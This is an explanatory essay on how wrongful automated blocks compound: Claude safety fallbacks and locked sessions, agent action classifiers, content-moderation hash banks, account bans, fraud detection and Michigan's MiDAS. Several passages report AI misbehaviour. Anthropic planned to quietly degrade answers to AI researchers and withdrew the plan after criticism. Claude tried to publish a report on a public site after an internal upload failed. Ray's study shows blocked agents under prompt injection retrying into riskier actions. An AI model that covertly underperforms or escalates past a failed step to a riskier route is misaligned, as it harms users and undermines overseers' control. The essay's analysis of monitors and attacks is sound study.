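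At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That could be true even if biologists got very poor service. If 2% of sessions were about biology, every one of them could have fallen back without bringing the figure below 95%.

Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current version, Fable 5.2, still uses fallbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that most Claude applications send requests flagged for biology to Opus 5 and those flagged for cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. Companies that build their own products on the model have to set up the fallback themselves. The 85% reduction compares two versions of Fable 5's classifier,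 so it is not an estimate for Fable 5.2.

Users can respond to a fallback only if they know about it. Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters were visible to users from the start. But Anthropic had also planned to make the model less effective, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after a public outcry and said it would make these safeguards visible. In its revised technical report on the model, Anthropic says they no longer differ in nature from its other safeguards.

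Hiding a downgrade makes it harder for an attacker to learn which wording gets through, but it also hides false positives. A researcher who gets a poor answer may blame the model or, worse, trust the answer, and the company gets no complaint that could reveal the error. A visible fallback is much milder, because the user can rephrase the question, apply for access or use another product.

### Sessions that stay blocked

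After a news routine run by the technology writer Loukides triggered a cybersecurity safeguard, his old session kept refusing even a request to save a file. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a web page by a Claude Code user who also sells a monthly digest on such problems, collects several similar complaints from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They come from people who were installing software on their own circuit boards, auditing their own computers or making their own programs more secure. After one flag, these users say, the safeguard blocked even "ok" and "continue".

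The page offers a plausible explanation. A chatbot has no separate memory of a conversation, so the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the safeguard reads all of this text, a passage that triggered it once will probably trigger it again, even if the new message is only "ok". This can lock the session even if nobody wrote a rule to do so. In one complaint, the agent had displayed a list of 17,000 lines that the safeguard apparently misclassified as dangerous.

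The pattern of the complaints supports this account. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. Loukides's experience also fits, since only the old session stayed blocked. But this is inferred without access to the system's internals, and a lasting mark on the session would look the same to the user.

To escape the restriction, the user has to clear the conversation or start another. The user's saved files survive, but the agent loses the instructions, partial results and explanations that had built up, and the user may have to pay for the computing needed to rebuild them. This hardly matters for a two-minute question, but an agent that has spent six hours tracing a fault could lose most of its work.

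These complaints don't show how often sessions lock. The page cites a count by *The Register*, a technology news site, of complaints about wrongful blocks in general, which rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. More users and more publicity would also produce more complaints, and the people complaining don't know how many sessions ran without trouble. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

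The safeguards can also interfere with auto mode. If a separate safety check refuses the request that Claude Code sends to auto mode's classifier, the classifier returns no verdict. Claude Code then blocks the agent's action, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, even though no classifier has judged it unsafe. It also leaves the action off the list of recent denials, where the user could normally mark it for a retry.

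### Disabled accounts

Starting a new session doesn't help someone whose account the provider has disabled, because the restriction applies to the person. Opening a second account to get around it may break the rules. The user can lose stored conversations, settings and paid access. If the account belongs to a company that built a product on the model, that company's customers lose the service as well.

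A company usually disables an account because of what it concludes about the user, either from one very serious flag or from a pattern of smaller ones. The owner normally has to appeal to get the account back, and Anthropic publishes totals for its bans and appeals. A classifier that is accurate enough for milder responses may be far too inaccurate for this one. Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate is tolerable when a block causes a retry, but would be disastrous if each block closed an account.

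### When a block changes what happens next

Operators often estimate a classifier's error rates by running it on records of what agents did when nothing stopped them. Even when those rates are correct, they can poorly predict what will happen once the classifier starts blocking, because a blocked agent does something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with a small example.

Suppose two agents each propose two actions, and the classifier gives every action the same score. Each agent's first action has a 20% chance of being a violation. If the system allows the first action, the second is always harmless. Records of the two agents running with nothing blocked therefore look identical, and so do the classifier's error rates on those records.

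If the operator wants no violations at all, it has to block both agents' first actions, since the scores don't separate harmless actions from violations. After the block, agent A gives up and proposes something harmless, which the operator can allow. Agent B tries again, and its new action has a 50% chance of being a violation, so the operator has to block that too. On average, the operator blocks 0.8 harmless actions by agent A and 1.3 by agent B, a difference that no amount of data from unblocked runs would have revealed.

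Another example shows why a fixed threshold can do badly when agents retry. An agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. Allowing a proposal ends the task, while blocking it leads to one retry. Every retry gets the same score, but 60% of retries after a blocked high-scoring proposal are violations, compared with 2% after a blocked low-scoring one.

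Ray calculated how many harmless proposals a system would have to block, on average, to keep violations to 5% of tasks.

| What the system can use | Harmless proposals blocked per task |
|---|---|
| Everything so far, including the first score | 0.551 |
| The current score and whether this is a retry | 0.863 |
| One fixed threshold on the current score | 1.137 |

The best system always blocks a high-scoring proposal and its retry. It also blocks about 65% of low-scoring proposals but allows their retries, which are almost always harmless. A system that doesn't store the first score can't distinguish these retries from those of high-scoring proposals, so it blocks many more harmless ones. The fixed threshold does worst, although all three rows use the same classifier and agent.

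Ray then tested a real agent, a small language model, on simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Some of the material it read contained hostile instructions. Without any blocking, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. A strict classifier cut that to 4 but blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A less strict classifier blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could have been due to chance. In the office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without blocking, but the strict classifier still reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

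To see what happened in individual tasks, Ray ran 389 of them again with and without each classifier and compared the pairs.

| Classifier | Attack succeeded only without blocking | Attack succeeded only with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

Ray concludes that blocks sometimes changed what the agent did next in a way that let a different attack succeed. That is likely, but these numbers don't measure how often it happened. Even without a classifier, the agent's behavior varied between runs, and attacks succeeded in 45 of these 389 tasks in one unblocked run and 38 in another. At least seven tasks therefore came out differently with no blocking, and the same randomness may explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with blocking. Running each task several times without blocking would help to separate the two causes.

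In a case Anthropic observed, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before auto mode stopped it. The upload failed because of an ordinary fault, but a wrongful block could also lead an agent to try something riskier. A test that checked only the original, harmless upload would have missed the dangerous attempt that followed.

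Frequent interruptions can also lead people to turn off the checks. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were driving its engineers to skip the checks. Locking the session after every block would probably lead more people to do this, and the classifier can't stop a dangerous command in a session where the user has switched it off.

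## How one error spreads in content moderation

When a coding session is wrongly locked, one user loses some work, but one wrong judgement on a social network can affect thousands of people because platforms reuse their decisions. A platform may apply its decision about one picture to every copy, count it against the person who posted it, close that person's other accounts, and pass the case to other companies or the police. Reuse saves reviewers from judging the same material repeatedly. But when a decision is wrong, the platform has to correct it everywhere it was used, and often corrects it in only one place.

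### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with raised batons who appeared to be beating and kicking someone on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022 because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank.

These banks store hashes, short codes that software computes from a picture or video and uses to identify copies. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule, Meta can add its hash to a bank, and software then finds and removes other copies. Meta checks only new uploads against some banks and also checks older posts against others, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company's public reply to the case. A scan of older posts would explain why Meta removed the cartoon so late.

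The cartoon broke no rule, and Meta should not have added it to the bank. The matching software worked as designed and removed copies across the platform. Of the users who lost posts, 215 appealed, and 98% of those appeals succeeded. Even so, the image stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals.

The Colombian user's appeal failed. Meta had first said the cartoon broke its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, and a second review kept the post down under a different policy, on violence and incitement. The user then turned to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta concluded that the cartoon was harmless only when the Board selected the case. It then restored this post and the other copies, and removed the image from the bank.

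The process did not link appeals back to the source of the removal. Reviewers decided whether to restore each post, but nobody had to find out why they kept restoring the same picture. Far fewer than 215 appeals would have been enough reason to check. Even if reviewers mistakenly restored 10% of correctly banked images, the chance that five in a row would independently restore the same one is 1 in 100,000.

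A bank can also do a lot of damage when nearly all its entries are correct, because some images circulate much more than others. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Images in the bank | Matching posts per image | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly added | 9,900 | 10 | 99,000 |
| Wrongly added | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

In this example, 99% of the images belong in the bank, but half of the removals are mistakes. In real banks, images added by mistake may also cause a disproportionate share of removals, since people share a popular political cartoon openly but have reasons to hide or alter illegal material. Outsiders can't check this, and at the time of the case Meta couldn't fully check it either. The Board found that Meta did not measure the accuracy of its banks for specific policies.

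### What Meta changed

The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked images that attract many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing images banked by mistake, and to publish how often its banks contain mistakes. In a reply last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first request in part. It said that most banks already had automatic alerts that send images to staff for review when appeals spike. Staff can then delete a harmless image from the bank and add it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents the system from removing it again. Adding a harmful image to the ignore bank by mistake would protect it everywhere.

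Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. The pause takes effect before anyone has established what went wrong. Meta did not give the thresholds, and it described a gradual rollout with different standards for different banks. For some established banks, teams already picked out images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

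Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one component could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is a fair point about individual posts. In the cartoon's case, though, the later step corrected about 210 posts and left the cause of the removals in place. A published error rate for the bank might have exposed this kind of failure.

### Discord's false matches and its software bug

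The software matched the cartoon correctly, but the cartoon's entry was wrong. Discord's trouble in 2026 began instead when its software matched harmless pictures to known harmful ones.

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by trimming the edge of a picture. Moderation systems therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or lightly edits an image. The software treats two images as a match if their hashes differ by less than a set amount. Raising this limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Images with simple, repeated patterns may be especially prone to false matches because they contain little detail to tell them apart.

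A larger collection also produces more false matches. If a harmless image has a one in a trillion chance of matching any particular entry, and the collection holds a million entries, about one harmless image in a million will match something. A service that receives 100 million images a day would then get about 100 false matches daily, and doubling the collection would double that number.

On Discord, the bug described earlier turned each false match into a ban that remained in place after the employee's review. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) reports that about 8,200 of the bans came between May and early July, and another 200 came on a single weekend when the matcher reacted to grid-like images.

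If staff reviewed every flag, as Discord says they do, they must have reached thousands of correct verdicts that had no effect on the bans. A daily count of accounts that were both cleared and banned would have revealed the fault within days. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company noticed the fault only after the burst of bans on that July weekend. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a screenshot from the game Minecraft.

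Discord's repair restores the pause and the way to lift it. It does not by itself make the matching more accurate, so the next person who posts a chessboard may still have to wait for a reviewer. That wait is reasonable, because the system will always make some false matches. The 8,400 bans are weak evidence of how accurate the matcher is, since a much more accurate one with the same bug would still have banned everyone it wrongly flagged.

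### Databases shared between companies

Companies also share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded. Child-protection organisations supply technology companies with hashes of known abuse images. Sharing helps because an offender who loses an account on one service can post the same video on another within minutes, and it means fewer employees have to look at the material.

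A shared database gives a wrong entry a much wider reach. If ten companies automatically remove images that match an entry, all ten repeat the first company's mistake. If each company instead has its own reviewers, who independently catch 80% of such mistakes, about two companies would still act on it. The number is probably higher, because a reviewer who knows that another company has already flagged an image may be slower to question it. Pooling also increases false matches. If a company adds nine partners' collections to its own, all the same size and with no overlap, it can expect ten times as many.

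Corrections also have to reach more companies. A user who wins an appeal on one service gets the post back there, but the database entry may belong to a company where that user has no account. Unless the service reports the error to the database's operator, and the operator notifies the other members, their services will keep removing the same picture. The cartoon case had the same problem, but here no single company can fix it.

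Some programmes share information about accounts rather than images. Lantern, a child-safety programme, lets companies exchange signs that an account is involved in abuse, such as an email address or username. A wrong entry about an account does more harm to one person than a wrong entry about an image, because it applies to everything they do rather than to one picture.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, the Oversight Board proposes that social media companies set up a similar programme for accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. Companies would use it to share details of the threat, give people at high risk a direct channel for reporting, and spread good practice on telling real threats from rhetoric. The Board's outline does not include a way to withdraw a mistaken report, which the programme would need from the start.

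### Strikes and immediate bans at Meta

The June 2026 decision describes two ways Meta permanently disables accounts. The slower one uses strikes. When Meta removes a post, it may also give the account a strike, depending on the context and how serious the violation was. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring restrictions, and Meta permanently disables an account that reaches a set number. Severe violations count towards a separate limit. Strikes expire after a year.

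Meta gives no strike for most violations if the post is more than 90 days old, or for more severe violations if it is more than four years old. These limits reduce the harm when a bank wrongly matches an old post. Under these rules, the Colombian cartoon would have been too old for a strike in most categories when Meta removed it, but not in the severe ones.

The faster route needs only one violation, if Meta considers it egregious. Examples include child sexual exploitation, a genuine risk of physical harm, and illegal activity involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation. This route removes the protection against isolated errors that comes from requiring several strikes. It also applies to rare offences, for which even an accurate classifier can have low precision. The argument for it is that someone could die if Meta waits for a second or third offence.

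The Board's case shows the strength of that argument. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third post called her a "whore". The journalist told the Board that the account's owner had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. Meta's staff examined the account only after she complained to employees she knew. In their first review, they removed the insult. After another complaint, they reviewed the account again and found the two threats, and Meta then disabled the account permanently.

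The account was close to its strike limit. Meta had restricted it ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the owner had kept breaking the rules. The Board agreed that the threats justified a permanent ban and found no less intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. Meta had referred the case itself, and the Board received no statement from the account's owner, but an innocent explanation for the posts was unlikely. The ban was correct but came too late, so the system's error was a false negative. The Board was "seriously concerned" that Meta had exposed the journalist to danger for a long time, and pointed out that a user without her contacts would have had no way to get help.

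The Board also found that the delay had been unfair to the account's owner. Meta dealt with several of his violations together during the later review, so he had fewer chances to learn from a penalty and stop. The penalties were also poorly suited to the offence. On Facebook, Meta suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods, but on Instagram it only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature that is open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers and that many people never use. Someone who posts abusive pictures could therefore go from a penalty they don't notice to losing their account. The Board suggested temporary suspensions and periods in which an account can read but not post.

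Meta's rules were hard to follow even for a careful reader. On one page, Meta said users might be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes, but on another it said ten. For egregious violations, staff relied on broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.

More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's conditions, mostly from people who said that Meta had disabled their accounts without a reason they understood or for a wrong one. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with a grievance are much more likely to comment, so the number of comments doesn't measure how often Meta makes mistakes. It did help persuade the Board that upholding one ban should not count as approval of Meta's wider approach. The Board made no formal recommendations in this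 pilot case. In December it took up another case, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture.

### Linked accounts and repeated bans

When Meta banned the account that threatened the journalist, it also disabled the user's other accounts. Two of these had targeted her too, so closing only the first would have done little. But this practice requires the platform to judge both that someone broke the rules and that another account is theirs. If each ban is correct 95% of the time and each link 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, both are correct in about 86% of cases. Shared computers and phones are an obvious source of wrong links.

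When a ban is wrong, extending it to the user's other accounts spreads the harm, even if the accounts are correctly linked. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces a BBC report about a man in Aberdeen, whom it calls David. Instagram suspended him on June 4, 2025, citing its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts.

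A wrongful ban can also lead a user to commit a real violation. Meta does not allow people it has banned to open new accounts. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board had opened one anyway, in some cases to buy the paid subscription that includes access to a support agent. Some said Meta had then banned the new account for evading the first ban. A reviewer who looked only at the second ban would find it correct.

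The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster about bans that year. One was a man with advanced lung cancer who lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules. Another was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC called Ryan. Instagram banned him in May under its child exploitation policy, and a human moderator apparently confirmed the decision in June. At the end of July the company apologised, said he had done nothing wrong and restored the account. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, he lost both his Instagram and Facebook accounts. He regained access to Facebook after two days, but not to Instagram.

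A ban that returns soon after a reversal suggests that Meta corrected the account's status but not whatever led to the ban. Instagram also suspended the personal account of a shop owner in the Netherlands five minutes after reinstating her accounts. Meta did not explain either case, so a new, unrelated error is also possible.

Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. It told *The Guardian*, as quoted in Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*, that wrongful suspensions had not increased. Meta often reversed a ban when the BBC raised it, which is good evidence that some bans were mistakes, but journalists tend to choose the most convincing cases, so these complaints can't show whether there was a wider problem. Meta also said in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments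 and images relating to children. If 1% of those removals had been wrong, more than 6,000 people would have faced a false accusation.

The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes Athenia Rodney, who has organised Juneteenth celebrations in New York for 17 years. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have labelled it correctly, and the mistake was holding Rodney responsible for it. A more accurate image classifier would not prevent that mistake. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after *The New York Times* intervened.

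Meta replied that all five bans the newspaper asked about came from its older tools, and that its newer AI tools make fewer mistakes. Both statements may be true. Fewer people would then be wrongly banned in future, but those already permanently banned would benefit only if Meta also re-examined the old decisions. Bans can also extend beyond social media. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta has banned three times, lost access to WhatsApp, which many Europeans use to arrange work and childcare.

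### One login for many services

In November 2026, Google mistakenly disabled the account of the developer known as Noah because software that detects hijacked accounts had wrongly flagged it. This is a different kind of system. It checks for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, not whether a post or request breaks the rules. When it wrongly flags an account, it locks out the owner it is supposed to protect.

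Noah could hardly have known this from the notice he received. According to Faisal, it said that the account seemed to be one of several used together to break Google's policies, and that a computer program might have created it. Noah later attributed the alarm to starting a trial subscription after a long period of inactivity. A user who believed the notice would have used the appeal to deny running a network of fake accounts, when the useful evidence was proof of identity.

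One Google login opens email, photographs, documents and many other companies' websites, so a single flag can cut off access to all of them. Suppose a person uses ten services, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of wrongly flagging them. The chance of at least one false flag is about 1% a year whether or not the services are linked. If the services are separate, a person who is wrongly flagged normally loses one. If any flag disables a shared login, they lose all ten, so the expected loss is ten times as large even though the classifiers haven't changed. Ed Andersen complained of a narrower case, in which a frozen payments account stopped both his advertising income and his YouTube earnings. He didn't say that he had lost his whole account.

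Closing the whole account makes sense when a thief has the password, because the thief could use the owner's email to reset other passwords. It is harder to justify when the suspicion concerns misuse of one product. According to Sharma, Google says that people who misuse Gemini or its programming tool Antigravity normally get a warning first and then lose access only to that product. Google also promised to let more suspended users restore their own accounts by confirming a code sent by text message. Faisal gives the start date as December 1. This should shorten many wrongful lockouts, but a false alarm can still close the whole account, and the code only helps users whose phone number still works.

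### A medical photograph and a police inquiry

An earlier Google case involved all of these problems and the police as well. Kashmir Hill reported it in *The New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, photographed his young son's genital infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. A doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

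Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. A classifier that Google had trained to recognise previously unseen abuse images had flagged the pictures, which were new and so had no match in a bank of known images. Google's procedure then called for a human reviewer to confirm the finding. The reviewer had the pictures but not the nurse's request. Mark explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected.

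He lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other accounts. Google reported him to the US clearing house for child exploitation, as the law requires when a company finds such material, and the report reached the San Francisco police. They obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files.

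The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark found out from a letter in December 2021. He sent the police report to Google and appealed again, but Google refused to restore the account.

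## How errors spread in fraud detection

When a bank or a benefits office makes a mistake like the one that lost Mark his Google account, it can take away the money a person lives on. Financial firms also share their suspicions with one another, and a government can take a disputed debt out of someone's wages before anyone has heard their side.

### Declined payments, holds and closed accounts

A bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether to approve a card payment, so it uses a classifier that compares the payment with the customer's usual behaviour. *Approaches to Fraud Detection on Credit Card Transactions Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2020) describes inputs such as how many payments the customer makes in a month, the average and largest amounts over eight months, and whether the seller is a restaurant or a petrol station.

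If the score reaches the threshold, the bank can decline the payment, hold the money or close the account. A customer whose payment is declined can often use another card, or confirm the purchase and try again. If the bank holds the money, the customer can't use it until someone investigates. If the bank closes the account, the customer can no longer receive wages or pay bills through it.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent. By the same estimate, about one customer in six had a genuine payment declined in the past year. If errors are independent, a customer who makes 500 payments a year would face that one-in-six risk even if the bank wrongly declined only 1 in 2,700 genuine payments.

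Wedge and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by giving a classifier more detail about each card's history. They calculated 237 features for every payment and tested the classifier on 1.852 million payments from a large multinational bank. It produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system and saved €190,000. It did about as well when they updated the histories only once a week, so a bank could do most of the calculation in advance.

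If a bank had four false alarms for every fraud it caught, and cut false alarms by 54% while catching the same frauds, it would still stop almost two genuine payments for each fraudulent one. These figures are from 2017 and don't describe today's classifiers. When only one alarm in five is right, texting customers to confirm a purchase is far easier to justify than closing their accounts. The bank also learns from their replies whether the payment was genuine, which it wouldn't learn by blocking the payment.

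### How Michigan's MiDAS system found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, could flag a claim for unemployment benefit, question the claimant, find fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it, all without a decision by staff. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

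MiDAS compared what claimants reported every two weeks with the wages their employers reported every quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks of the quarter, a method known as income spreading. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spreading the $6,500 over the quarter makes it look as if they earned $500 every week and hid those wages while claiming benefits.

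One claimant's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement with the agency, so her case illustrates the calculation but doesn't show that she was innocent.

After flagging a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, the system issued a finding of intentional fraud. It issued the same finding if they denied intent but chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them.

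Many people never saw the questions. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had long since found work and stopped checking their accounts. Its emails didn't mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to the same addresses after earlier letters came back.

Failing to reply is weak evidence of fraud in these conditions. Suppose that 10% of flagged claimants have committed fraud, and that 60% of them fail to reply, compared with 50% of the others. Only about 12% of the people who didn't reply would then have committed fraud, yet MiDAS would treat them all as guilty.

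For overpayments of $500 or more, claimants had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month. One claimant faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment, and the agency could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Many learned of the finding only after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed.

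### What Michigan's reviews found

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first results, which are the source of the commonly quoted 93% error rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

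| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, announced in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% figure is accurate for the first review, but 85% is a better estimate for all computer-resolved cases. The agency's director, Dale (2023), still applied the 93% figure to the entire system seven years later. Neither figure includes the 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled.

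According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Michigan law requires intent for a finding of fraud, and MiDAS had no way to assess it. The system may often have correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the fraud label led to the heaviest penalties.

Some reversals also reflected missing evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaging wages over a quarter. Reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures for the review, and employers often didn't. A few of the people cleared may therefore have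 been guilty, although the agency should never have found fraud on that evidence.

Involving staff was a poor safeguard for the same reasons. Staff could make findings themselves, but they used the same decision trees and averaged wages as the computer. The lower reversal rate in their cases may mean that some used better judgement, or that the agency sent them stronger cases.

It is also unclear how much of the work was fully automatic. The final review implies that the computer resolved 64% of the cases. But the district court's opinion cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings potentially came from what claimants in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". A single case could pass through several stages, some handled by staff and others overnight by the computer, so the share depends on what counts as fully automatic.

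The agency had little financial reason to notice the problem. A state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016). The backlog had started to grow before MiDAS launched, so the system wasn't its only cause.

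These errors came from fixed rules and data matching. The court describes no classifier that learned from examples and no score that measured uncertainty. MiDAS therefore isn't evidence of how often machine learning misjudges people, but it shows how much harm a rule can do after an ordinary mismatch between two records. The mismatch was a reasonable basis for asking a question, but when the question went unanswered, the rule imposed a debt five times the original sum.

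### The Bauserman case

Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted $19,910 from him. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he appealed on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on September 9, 2015. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings void, and it then returned his money.

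Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as too late. It reversed its decision in November 2015, almost 16 months after finding him ineligible.

Both men got their money back early in the case, but the question of compensation took much longer to resolve. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. This excluded anyone the agency had started collecting from during the system's first 17 months. In 2022, the court ruled 4 to 3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to a fair process.

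The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people were due a share. The agency says computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, but Michigan Public (2023) notes that only some of them had lost money. The agency had separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its reviews.

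A federal lawsuit went less well for claimants. The district court saw "strong evidence" that the system's procedures fell short of basic fairness but refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a group. Some had received confusing notices and others none, and income spreading had affected only part of the group. Even when an automated system accuses thousands of people at once, a court may have to examine what happened to each of them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended the claims against two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law.

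### Travel records and child benefit in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK to qualify. In 2025 it used Home Office travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how a fairly successful trial became a much less accurate programme.

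In the 2024 trial, the Home Office picked out claimants whose flight records suggested they had been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then removed from the list anyone whose tax records showed continuing work in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It concluded that 61% of them were ineligible.

HMRC began the larger programme in August 2025 without the employment check, because the experienced staff weren't available and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office's comparison also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had started. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

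The flight data came mainly from details that passengers give before travelling, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reports that Sharna Vincent's family cancelled a trip to Portugal in 2023 because of a serious illness and received a letter about it two years later. The data also left out ferries and trains. Someone could fly from Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border without leaving a record of coming home.

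That gap affected Northern Ireland far more than the rest of the UK. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in a letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible (Marks, 2026). The letter's figures imply a rate of about 60% in the rest of the UK.

In October, HMRC restored a simpler version of the employment check, which cleared 5,327 people. If HMRC had run this check first, it would have suspended about 18,500 claimants, roughly half of whom were eligible. Removing the check was therefore a serious mistake, but it explains only part of the decline from the trial's results. The longer period probably contributed. HMRC also began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which helped genuine claimants but may have let some ineligible ones through.

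The apparent accuracy of the programme changed greatly as cases closed.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
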